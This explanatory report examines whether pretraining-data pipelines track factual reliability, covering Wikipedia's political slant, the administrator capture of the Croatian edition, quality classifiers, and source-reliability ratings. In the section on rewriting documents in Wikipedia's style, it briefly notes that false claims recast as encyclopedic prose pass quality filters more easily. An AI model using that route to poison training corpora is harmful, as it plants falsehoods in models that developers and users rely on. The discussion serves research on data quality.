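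Wikipedia's political coverage became much more balanced between 2002 and 2010, with the average slant score going from −0.53 to −0.07. But most individual articles changed only slightly. Articles started in 2002 averaged −0.53 in their first year and still averaged −0.29 in their ninth. Only 27 of the 70,668 articles moved from one extreme to the other. The average improved mainly because editors added many new articles with little slant or the opposite slant.

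A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If an encyclopedia has 100 articles with a score of −0.50 and adds 900 with a score of −0.03, then:

new average = (100 × −0.50 + 900 × −0.03) / 1,000 = −0.077

The encyclopedia looks nearly neutral, although nobody has changed a word in the first 100 articles. Someone who reads only one of those articles still gets a slanted account. A language model trained on all 1,000 would learn from a more balanced collection, but its training data would have no balancing text on a subject that only a slanted article covers.

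A later comparison is more favourable to revision. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with Britannica articles on the same subjects. The Wikipedia articles leaned more towards the Democrats and were further from neutral overall, but because they were also longer, the two hardly differed per word. The gap was smaller for articles with more revisions and disappeared in the most-revised quarter, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia’s not as biased as you might think*.

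The two results are compatible if removing slant takes a lot of revision and most articles get little. But the comparison with Britannica covered different articles at one point in time, so it can't show that the revisions caused the neutrality. Comparing articles on the same subject removes some differences between topics, but heavily revised articles may have had more moderate editors or better sources from the beginning.

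Counting phrases is also an imperfect way to measure bias. "Civil rights" is among the Democratic phrases, but a fair article on the civil rights movement can hardly avoid it. An article scores zero if it uses both parties' vocabulary about equally, even if it doesn't give each view the space it deserves.

In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) followed the pages of US politicians around the 2024 presidential election and classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. Both the number of edits and their revert-risk scores rose around major political events. Pages about Republicans, above all Donald Trump's, had more edits and a higher revert risk than those about Democrats. These findings don't explain the difference. The edits to Republicans' pages may have been worse, or they may have resembled edits that people had reverted in the past for other reasons.

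Editors responded quickly to high-risk edits, but lower-risk problematic edits could remain for long periods. Only about 1% of the edits that Formisano and colleagues classified contained overt misinformation, and the problem was more often biased language than a factual error. Filters and patrollers are poorly equipped to handle biased language, so someone has to notice the wording and argue about it.

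### How a few administrators captured the Croatian edition

Everything so far assumes that editors who disagree are free to take part. From at least 2011 to 2020, they were not free to do so on the Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, reconstructed what happened from 15 interviews with Wikipedia editors and others involved in running its projects.

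One example was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It gave professional historians and known Holocaust deniers equal weight on the number of victims. The article thus attributed each view to its holders, as in an honest settlement, but did not follow the rule of due weight.

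The takeover began with appointments. The edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active bureaucrat, an official who can appoint or remove administrators. People rose to positions of power mainly through personal ties to this group. According to a steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all editions), another leading administrator installed two friendly checkusers, who can see the technical data used to detect when one person is using several accounts. The steward said one of them later fabricated such data.

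The administrators could then control each stage of a dispute. They agreed on their positions in private chats, presented them on the site as a common view, and used fake accounts to influence elections. The edition had no written policy on when an administrator may block someone, and its page on administrators contained no procedure for removing one. One editor described an administrator who cited a rule against hate speech to block a person for pointing out the edition's far-right bias. Another said administrators had repeatedly deleted this editor's additions on LGBT subjects over details of language or style.

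Under these conditions, consensus becomes meaningless, because if administrators block the people who object and others give up, only editors who agree remain. Someone who looked only at the talk pages or at how rarely editors reverted the text could have wrongly concluded that the question was settled.

The correction came from outside the edition's own procedures. Editors took their complaints to Meta-Wiki, where the communities of all language editions discuss shared matters. Croatian media and the news site Balkan Insight also reported on the problem. By 2020, volunteers had gotten many of the administrators removed, and the worst offenders were banned from editing Wikipedia entirely. The Wikimedia Foundation published its own assessment in 2021, after most of this had happened. The new administrators have since added basic rules on their own conduct, but in October 2022 the blocking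 policy was still a proposal.

### Why the neighbouring editions resisted

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can largely understand one another and can choose among four Wikipedias. Kharazian and colleagues found some nationalist bias on all four, but only the Croatian edition lost control of its decision-making.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
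| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | No |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | Yes |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | No |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | No |

The editions with the fewest editors were not taken over, so a small community alone doesn't explain the takeover that did occur. The researchers suggest that the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were not worth taking over. Both had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one had little appeal for nationalists because it doesn't belong to a single nation.

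The Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian one, but it distributed power early. One of its founders recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. These quick promotions meant that no small group controlled appointments. Editors described the community as about half liberal and half right-wing, with neither side dominating.

The Serbian edition also had formal rules for blocking users and removing administrators. Only users with accounts at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote on administrators, which made it harder to win with fake accounts. Wikimedia Serbia, a local non-profit, recruited new people and brought the project more outside attention, but it did not usually get involved in article content.

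These explanations are plausible, but they rest mainly on a comparison of two editions that differed in many ways. For example, Serbian has 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian has 4.9 million. None of the researchers speaks the languages fluently, and two former administrators whom others had accused of leading the takeover did not reply to them. Still, the pattern may not be unique, as editors have made similar complaints about the Azerbaijani edition, including private decision-making, misuse of blocks and distorted articles on the Armenian genocide.

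### When does argument improve an article?

Argument is most likely to improve an article when enough people with different views take part, they accept the same rules about sources, and the losing side can appeal to someone the winners don't control.

The evidence that more editors and more varied views improve articles is correlational, although studies of both quality and slant support it. Two people who disagree may just wear each other out, and a large group that agrees has little reason to look for mistakes. Shared sourcing rules are important because they let opponents settle a question without changing each other's politics. An editor who dislikes a claim may still accept it when several good sources support it. No study cited here isolates this effect, but it is hard to see how the editors who close discussions could weigh arguments without such a standard.

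The Croatian case shows most clearly why an outside appeal is needed. The edition had the same core content policies as every other Wikipedia, but they didn't help as long as the people who applied them also decided who could object. The appeal eventually worked, but it took years. Any corpus built from a snapshot of the Croatian edition taken between 2017 and 2020 would have contained the false description of Jasenovac.

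## Do today's quality filters measure reliability?

Data curators can't argue over each web page as Wikipedia's editors do over a disputed paragraph, so they leave most of the judging to quality classifiers. The classifiers' scores mainly reflect a page's topic and style. In the most direct test of reliability, a copy of the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets nearly the same scores. Three newer classifiers gave web pages higher scores after a language model, told not to change the facts, rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia.

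### How a quality classifier works

To build a quality classifier, a curator collects positive examples, which represent the kind of text the corpus should contain, and negative examples, which are usually random web pages. A program then learns to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest designs, it gives a weight to each word or short phrase and combines the weights into a score between 0 and 1:

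score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is how often the first word or phrase occurs on the page, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. Finally, the curator chooses a cut-off and drops every page that scores below it, or keeps each page with a probability that rises with its score.

On the hobbyist's page about the Eiffel Tower, words such as "lattice" and "engineer" might raise the score, and "click here" might lower it. Correcting the opening year from 1899 to 1889 would hardly change the score unless the two years had very different weights.

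A filter makes a corpus more reliable only if it removes a larger share of the pages with false claims than of the other pages. If f is the share of pages with a false claim before filtering, k₁ the share of those pages that the filter keeps and k₀ the share of the other pages that it keeps, then:

share of false pages after filtering = f·k₁ / [f·k₁ + (1 − f)·k₀]

Suppose 7% of pages contain a false claim. A filter that keeps 10% of those pages and 10% of the rest leaves the share at 7%, even though it discards 90% of all pages. A filter that keeps 5% of the pages with a false claim and 10% of the rest lowers the share to 3.6%.

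### Early filters looked for text like Wikipedia

GPT-3's developers trained a quality classifier with positive examples from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and negative examples from Common Crawl. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt this classifier from the published description, using 80 million words from each positive source and 240 million from Common Crawl. The copy classified 91.7% of the test data correctly.

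Some of the positive examples would not have satisfied Wikipedia's editors. The Daily Mail, with 58,000 documents, was the ninth most common site in the open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that Gururangan and colleagues used. The classifier therefore learned to give high scores to text that resembled the Daily Mail, which English Wikipedia had deprecated as a source in 2017.

CCNet, a filter from 2020, had no negative examples. Its developers trained a small language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each web page. The measure, perplexity, comes directly from the training loss:

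perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A low perplexity means that the page's wording resembles Wikipedia's. Curators sorted pages by perplexity and kept the third or two-thirds with the lowest perplexity. A wrong year also has little effect on perplexity. If "1899" has a loss of 8 where "1889" would have had 5, the average loss of a 500-token page rises by 3/500, and its perplexity by 0.6%.

Meta's LLaMA (2023) came closest to using editorial judgement. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Editors had chosen these pages as sources, so the positive examples were probably more reliable than average. But the classifier learned only from the pages' text, so it could score the rest of the web on wording and subject matter but not on the publisher, which an editor would consider.

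*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined what such filters select. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify each site's subject and creator, and ran rebuilt versions of ten filters on another page from each site. When they kept only the top 10% of pages by the LLaMA-style score, 28% of the pages from news and media sites survived. When they removed only the bottom 10%, they lost 21% of the pages from a group of sites whose descriptions featured words such as "blog". A filter with no preference for any subject would have kept 10% of each group in the first case and removed 10% in the second.

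The filters also differed in what they scored as similar to Wikipedia. Across topics, the perplexity filter's scores correlated at only 0.38 with those of a classifier that used Wikipedia as its positive examples, but at 0.86 with those of a program that only detects English.

### Newer filters look for explanations and school lessons

In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues compared different sets of positive examples for training a quality classifier, keeping other conditions equal. They trained a classifier on each set with fastText, a fast program that classifies text by its words and phrases. They then kept the top 10% of pages, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them and tested it. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 tests and is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

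| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Text written to answer questions worked better as examples for the filter than encyclopedia text. The differences in MMLU deserve less weight, because guessing among the four options gives 25%. Li and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the selected pages, so Wikipedia's low rank as a source of examples isn't evidence about its reliability. They also tried a crude measure of reputation, keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. In a test with smaller models, this lowered CORE from 27.5 to 26.1, while the best fastText classifier raised it to 30.2.

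FineWeb-Edu, another open corpus from 2024, used grades instead of positive and negative examples. Its developers had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades, because running the large one on the whole web would have cost too much. The usual cut-off is 3.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the grading instructions. A page gets its first point for basic information on an educational topic, and more if it is coherent, suits the school curriculum, resembles a textbook chapter and is easy to follow. The grader doesn't have to check whether the page is correct or names its sources. Material too advanced for schoolchildren loses points, so a peer-reviewed paper may well score below a simple tutorial,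 even though Wikipedia's editors would generally prefer the paper as a source.

The small FineWeb-Edu model also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text. If a curator gives it only the beginning of a long article, errors further down don't affect the score.

### What recent corpora use

Most open corpora from 2026 refine these methods. *FLUX* (2026) introduces another filtering method and describes existing web pipelines as sharing largely the same core design. *GneissWeb* (Gohari et al., 2026) presents a corpus whose filter combines several classifiers. *CORTEX* (2026) trains a small model to copy a larger one's quality judgements and adds a classifier that uses publication dates to judge whether a page is still relevant. The date classifier could help with outdated claims, but not with claims that were wrong from the start.

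Curators also use the scores to weight data. The *Olmo 3* team divided each topic into 20 quality tiers to decide which pages to repeat. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the weights for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, a large English web corpus. The developers used the high-quality class three times and the medium-high class once, and left out the medium class, which was about twice as large as the other two together.

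Classifiers can also misjudge the qualities they were built to measure. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports finding, while a model was already in training, that some translated advertisements and everyday conversations had received high scores.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explicitly defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. That prediction is a proxy for benchmark performance, "not intrinsic document quality". Under this definition, a false page counts as high-quality data if it improves benchmark results.

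### Reliable and unreliable news outlets

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's filter tracked factual reliability. They used their copy of the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' score distributions did not differ significantly (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.085, above the usual limit of 0.05).

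A result like this sometimes only means that the sample was too small. Here, the sample sizes and the p-value (which corresponds to a test value of about 1.26) imply a very small gap:

largest gap ≈ 1.26 × √[(9,900 + 7,700) / (9,900 × 7,700)] ≈ 0.019

At any cut-off, the shares of articles the filter kept from the two groups would have differed by no more than about two percentage points. A gap that small could matter only at a very strict cut-off, where the filter would keep few articles from either group.

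The ratings applied to whole outlets, however. Because unreliable outlets also print correct football results and reliable ones make mistakes, the two groups of articles differed less in accuracy than the labels suggest. All the articles were news, which the filter had learned to favour, and it may do better at separating news from scams and spam. The filter also dates from 2020, and neither *DataComp-LM* nor Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeat the test with newer classifiers, although nothing in the newer designs would obviously change the outcome.

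The scores varied much more with features that have little to do with truth. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those on Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those on food. Articles with "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Schools in urban areas, and in places with more educated adults and more expensive homes, had somewhat higher average scores. In essays from an English-language exam, the assigned question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

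Some of these preferences make sense for a general corpus, since an encyclopedia-like article often contains more information than a personal anecdote. But they don't help separate a correct article from an incorrect one on the same subject.

### The same facts in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style of 100,000 documents while keeping the information the same. They drew the documents at random from FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu was selected, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep all facts, including exact dates, names and places, to add nothing new and to stay within 10% of the original length. Three classifiers, two of them from NVIDIA's NemoCurator software, then scored both versions from about 0 to 5.

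| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Rewritten documents that newly passed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | More than 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(For FineWeb-Edu, the researchers give about 7% in their summary.) Most documents still failed, because the average page scores far below 3. But web corpora are so large that even 6% matters. Of a billion similar pages, about 60 million would newly pass.

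In one example, a customer's review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. The rewritten version, headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", scored 2.76, just below the cut-off. The score of a lesson on binary code barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15. When the researchers sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose in every area.

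The higher scores after rewriting are defensible as a measure of educational value, because the grading instructions mention coherence and a clear style, and a well-organised page is easier to learn from. They are not defensible as a measure of reliability. Rewriting that preserved the claims left them as true as before. The language model also likely introduced mistakes in at least some of the 100,000 documents, which would have made those documents less reliable while the scores rose.

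The experiment also suggests a way to manipulate corpora. Someone who wants to get false claims into training data could raise the chance that they pass a quality filter by rewriting them in encyclopedic prose, without making them more plausible.

Part of the problem lies with the large model whose grades the small one copies. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students score each of 100 documents, following the same instructions as the model. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of FineWeb-Edu's grader. Two sampling choices probably made this gap larger than it would be for typical web pages. The researchers picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, and they spread the sample evenly over the model's grades. The sample therefore contained far more high grades than the web does, and a noisy grader's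 high grades are partly due to chance.

A grader that scores every page too high does little harm, because the curator can raise the cut-off. Scoring polished pages too high relative to plain ones is harmful, and the rewriting test suggests that this happens. The students, too, graded educational value and did not check facts.

### Rewriting the web as an encyclopedia

Some developers now rewrite web text and train on the result. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the five prompts that NVIDIA uses. One has a language model paraphrase a page in Wikipedia's formal English, and the other four have it turn the page into questions and answers, a summary, a list of facts or a textbook passage. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* developers applied five such prompts to pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots and produced 2.1 trillion tokens,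 several hundred times as many as in Dolma 3's copy of Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

These methods copy the form of a Wikipedia article without the checking that is supposed to go into one. A model that follows the instructions will restate the hobbyist's wrong opening year for the Eiffel Tower, 1899, in a neutral sentence with no citation. If the hobbyist had written "I think it was 1899", the paraphrase might leave out "I think".

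Rewrites sometimes imitate Wikipedia's useful norm of attributing opinions to the people who hold them. In the tea example, the customer's praise became a statement about how "the user described it". But if the attributed claim is factual, there is nobody to ask for a source.

Niklaus and colleagues tested the benefits of rewriting by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts of rewritten and original text. The original text came from FineWeb pages with high educational scores. Models trained on the original text alone averaged 11.82 across 12 benchmarks. Adding the Wikipedia-style version raised the average to 13.14, still below the 13.77 for the corpus from *DataComp-LM*. Turning the pages into mathematical word problems worked best, at 15.31. So rewriting helps, but the encyclopedic style isn't especially valuable.

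Two of their other findings could encourage curators to care even less about where the facts come from. A rewriting model with about 1 billion parameters was large enough for most prompts, and the quality of the source pages made little difference if the original text in the mix was good. A curator who looks only at benchmark scores could therefore use a small model to rewrite poor pages, and a model of that size is unlikely to detect many of the errors in them.

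### Do better benchmark scores mean more reliable text?

The developers of these filters can fairly reply that they set out to raise benchmark scores for the same amount of computation, not to measure reliability, and that the scores did rise. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, models trained on FineWeb's high-scoring text averaged 11.82, compared with 8.83 for its low-scoring text. Gohari et al. report a gain of 2.73 percentage points over FineWeb on 11 benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Li and colleagues' full corpus reached 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the best earlier open-data model, and used 40% less computation.

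These gains need not reflect an improvement in reliability. MMLU includes many factual questions, and a model that had learned from false pages should get more of them wrong, but a filter can raise the score without removing a larger share of the false pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and used a language model to check whether each supported or contradicted the correct answer. On average, they found 2.03 supporting and 0.14 contradicting pages per question in astronomy, 2.67 and 0.17 in college biology, and 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics. Of the pages that took a side in these subjects, 6% to 8% contradicted the correct answer. If a filter doubles the share of astronomy pages in a corpus, correct and incorrect alike, the model still does better on the exam because the correct pages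 outnumber the incorrect ones.

This explanation fits earlier research, cited in *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), that attributes much of FineWeb-Edu's success to its preference for subjects that benchmarks cover, such as science and academic writing. *Gaperon* also found that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web, which could inflate results. But leakage doesn't seem to explain the gains in *DataComp-LM*. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and retrained their model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

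*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) questions the common assumption that text resembling a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia, is better for training. According to Mohri and colleagues, it found that filtering with a classifier can improve benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting text that curators consider high quality.

Choosing data by benchmark score can even work against reliable sources. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a technical forum. The CORE benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same mix had raised the scores of three weaker corpora. Wikipedia was only one part of the mix, so it may not have caused the drop. But a curator who follows the benchmark would use less of the whole mix without needing to know how accurate any part of it was.

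### Asking the grader about accuracy

An obvious remedy is to put accuracy into the grading instructions, as Godey and colleagues did for *Gaperon*, a family of French and English models. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 web pages as low, medium or high quality, using six criteria from an earlier NVIDIA classifier. One was "factual reliability and use of credible sources". The others were clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a smaller model to predict the labels from the first 512 tokens of each page.

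Models trained mainly on the selected text wrote better than comparable ones, according to a language model that judged their output, but they scored lower on benchmarks than most models of similar size. A curator who competes on benchmarks therefore has little reason to copy the method. The lower scores aren't evidence that accurate text hurts benchmark performance, because the researchers combined all six criteria into one label and did not report how accurate the selected pages were, and because the models also differed from their competitors in other ways.

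The label is also a limited measure of accuracy. The grader could not look anything up, so it relied on facts it had already learned and on whether a page seemed trustworthy. It could probably check the opening date of the Eiffel Tower this way, but not that of a village church. Good grammar and depth can also offset a false claim in a page's grade. The small model labelled 77 of 1,462 low-quality test pages (about 5%) as high-quality.

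### What the scores measure

Quality scores mostly measure how closely a page's subject, style and organisation resemble those of examples that a curator or a language model has approved. They also predict fairly well whether training on similar pages will raise benchmark scores. They do not measure whether a page's claims are true, whether its author checked them or whether its citations support them.

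Filtering may still make a corpus somewhat more reliable than the raw web, because the classifiers remove a lot of spam and advertising, which probably contain more false claims than school lessons do. But this improvement would be a by-product, and it should be smallest for well-written pages with wrong facts.

Those pages matter most for large models. Mohri and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters. In their comparison of five filters, models that were large enough and trained for long enough did best with no filter. Large models could even benefit from extra documents whose words had been shuffled. Extrapolating to the whole crawl, they estimate that unfiltered text would give better results at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Filtering therefore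 still helps for now, though such a long extrapolation is uncertain.

Mohri and colleagues expect an exception for false text that looks like good text. If a model is trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen, it will learn that claim, whatever its size. If they are right, the messy pages that today's filters remove will do less and less harm to large models, but the well-written errors that the filters let through will remain harmful.

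A direct test would reverse the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. Researchers could leave the style of each page alone, change correct dates, names and quantities to wrong ones, and see whether the quality score falls. The score from a classifier that reads only the page probably would not fall much, because the evidence that a detail is wrong lies outside the page. A curator could get some of that evidence from ratings of the page's publisher.

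## Could source ratings decide what a model is trained on?

A quality classifier works from a page's text, but a curator also knows which website the page came from. If someone has rated that website unreliable, the curator can drop all its pages or train on them less often. Both are easy to program, but whether they make a model more accurate depends on how many websites have ratings, how good those ratings are, and how false text in the training data affects a model.

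### Dropping and weighting

A simple weighting rule multiplies the amount of text from each domain (a website's address, such as dailymail.co.uk) by a reliability weight:

probability that a training token comes from domain i = nᵢrᵢ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens from domain i and rᵢ is the domain's weight, from 0 (dropped) to 1. The table applies the rule to three domains, using invented numbers.

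| Domain | Tokens | Claims that are false | Weight | Share of training, no ratings | Share with weights | Share if the hoax site is dropped and the rest left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 200 million | 2% | 1.0 | 20% | 42% | 29% |
| Tabloid | 500 million | 6% | 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 71% |
| Hoax site | 300 million | 20% | 0.1 | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| **False claims overall** | | | | **9.4%** | **5.2%** | **4.9%** |

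Weighting and dropping do almost equally well in this example, and combining them would reduce false claims to 4.2%. Weighting increases a source's share of the training text if its weight is above the average, so the tabloid's share rises slightly because its weight is 0.5 and the average is 0.48. A curator who wants less of the tabloid has to give it a lower weight. Dropping the hoax site also discards the 80% of its claims that are true, some of which may appear nowhere else.

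Curators already exclude some web domains, but seldom because they are unreliable. Olmo 3's blocklists, for instance, covered spam and adult sites. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports for ways of removing harmful text and listed only one model family, Falcon, under blacklists of web addresses. For the multilingual model BLOOM, language-technology researchers held hackathons to compile a list of domains to include, which is closer to how Wikipedia's editors work. Weighting sources by reliability is so far only a proposal.

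### Most websites have no rating

English Wikipedia's perennial sources list covers about a thousand domains. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets, covers around 8,000, according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). The largest set of expert scores that Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *CrediBench* covers 11,520 domains. Their monthly maps of Common Crawl contain 45 to 51 million domains, even after excluding sites with very few links, so the expert scores cover roughly one domain in 4,000.

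Counting domains understates how much text source ratings cover, because large sites hold much more text than small ones. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022), two rating databases each covered between 20% and 60% of the links that US politicians shared. But politicians link to a lot of news, so the ratings would probably cover less of a web crawl, which also contains millions of shops, hobby pages and company sites.

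The weight given to unrated domains matters more than any single rating. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a search system that gives every unrated domain a trust score of 0.0, the same as the worst possible source. That may be tolerable when the system needs only ten good documents, but a training weight of 0 would exclude most of the web. A default of 1 would weight unknown sites as heavily as the best newspapers. A more sensible default is the average reliability of unrated sites, which a curator could estimate by having people check claims from a random sample of them.

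### Can software rate the rest?

Wikipedia's edit history contains indirect evidence about sources that nobody has formally discussed. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, trained a model to use it. They collected about 420,000 articles on five topics, such as climate change and history, in all available languages. For each cited domain, they computed 52 features that don't depend on the language of the text:

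- **Popularity:** how many articles cite the domain.
- **Permanence:** how long it stays. If an editor first cited a domain 1,000 days ago and it has been in the article for 900 of them, its score on one such measure is 0.9.
- **Users:** how many people add or remove it, and how many of them have accounts.

The training labels came from the English perennial sources list. Generally reliable domains were positive examples, and generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted domains were negative examples. The researchers left out sources without a consensus. For English articles on climate change, the strongest sign of an unreliable source was that registered editors removed it. Sources that stayed in articles for a long time tended to be reliable.

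D'Ignazi and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (how many of the domains flagged as unreliable really are) with recall (how many of the unreliable domains the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, averaged over the reliable and unreliable classes, was about 0.80 for the languages with the most active editors and 0.65 for the middle group, and it varied widely for the smallest. On climate change, only 44% of the models for small languages beat random guessing. Training on all languages together improved results for small languages, but a model trained only on English transferred poorly to other languages.

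These results are partly circular. Editors remove deprecated sources because they are on the list, so the model may be learning to recognise enforcement of the list it is supposed to predict. When the researchers used only edits from before the list appeared in 2018, performance fell noticeably but did not collapse, so editors were evidently already treating good and bad sources differently before the list existed. The method also works only for domains that Wikipedia cites. The researchers found 376,566 of them, less than 1% of the domains in a monthly crawl.

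*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merges two existing lists of dubious websites, Zimdars's and one based on MBFC's ratings, into a dataset of 2,672 domains. Each domain gets a score between 0 and 1 based on its category (0 for fake, 0.2 for unreliable, 0.5 for mixed), an existing credibility score, the number of fact-checks about it, its popularity and its age. If a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category.

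Signals are often missing. Only 2.5% of the domains had any fact-checks in Google's database, and only 26% were among the million most popular sites. An "unreliable" site that is 14 years old and has no other data would score about 0.2, the score its category alone would give it. The formula also rewards age, although the researchers found that age is a poor indicator of misinformation, since the median site on their list was 14 years old. So CRED-1 mostly makes existing verdicts easier to use. It can help a curator drop or down-weight known bad sites, but it contains just eight reliable ones, and Loth and colleagues warn that the reliability of a missing domain is unknown.

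Only *CrediBench* attempts to cover the whole web. Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict the expert scores from each website's text and the links between sites. Always guessing the average score gave a mean error of 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best model, which combined text, links and changes over several months, reduced this to 0.107. The chatbot model GPT-5-mini, given only the domain name, had an error of 0.162, hardly better than guessing the average, and often gave no answer.

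An average error of 0.107 is small enough for adjusting weights slightly, but too large for deciding which sites to delete. The largest error was 0.515, about half the scale. The experts rated mainly news sites, so the error could be larger for other sites, such as a hobbyist's page on the Eiffel Tower.

Kondrup and colleagues also report 85% accuracy at classifying domains as credible or not credible, but most of the labels for that task concern phishing, in which a site imitates another to steal passwords. A model trained only on the misinformation labels got 47.1% right across all categories, no better than chance. Phishing and misinformation are evidently different problems. Google's security service flagged only two of the 2,672 sites in CRED-1.

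### How far do the lists agree?

Professional raters of news sites largely agree. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* compared ratings from NewsGuard, which employs journalists to rate news sites, with a list compiled from academic and fact-checking sources. On the 1,677 domains they shared, their agreement about which were untrustworthy was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) describes a comparison that found six sets of expert ratings similar enough to merge into one score, which *CrediBench* uses.

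Wikipedia's list fits this pattern less well. D'Ignazi and colleagues found only 272 of its 1,156 domains in MBFC's data, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly aligned. English Wikipedia's editors also consider MBFC generally unreliable. A curator who merged CRED-1 with the perennial sources list would therefore be relying on a rater that Wikipedia's editors reject.

The lists of different Wikipedia editions have little in common. In 2023, Baigutanova and colleagues found such lists in 12 languages, but editors were actively maintaining only six. They compared three with the English one:

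| Edition | Domains on its list | Share also on the English list | Approximate number shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 211 | 17.5% | 37 |
| Swedish | 51 | 54.9% | 28 |
| Russian | 60 | 15.0% | 9 |

This overlap measures whether editors discussed the same sources, not whether they reached the same verdict. Low overlap is natural, because Russian editors have more reason to discuss Russian newspapers. But the editions also disagree. Some sources that the English edition has deprecated or blacklisted have no consensus in the Russian or Chinese lists. The Chinese edition often cites huanqiu.com, a Chinese Communist Party tabloid that English editors consider untrustworthy. Local editors may know a source better, or they may share its biases, and the overlap can't show which.

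### What happens when a corpus contains less false text?

Even perfect ratings would be of little use if models ignored false text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

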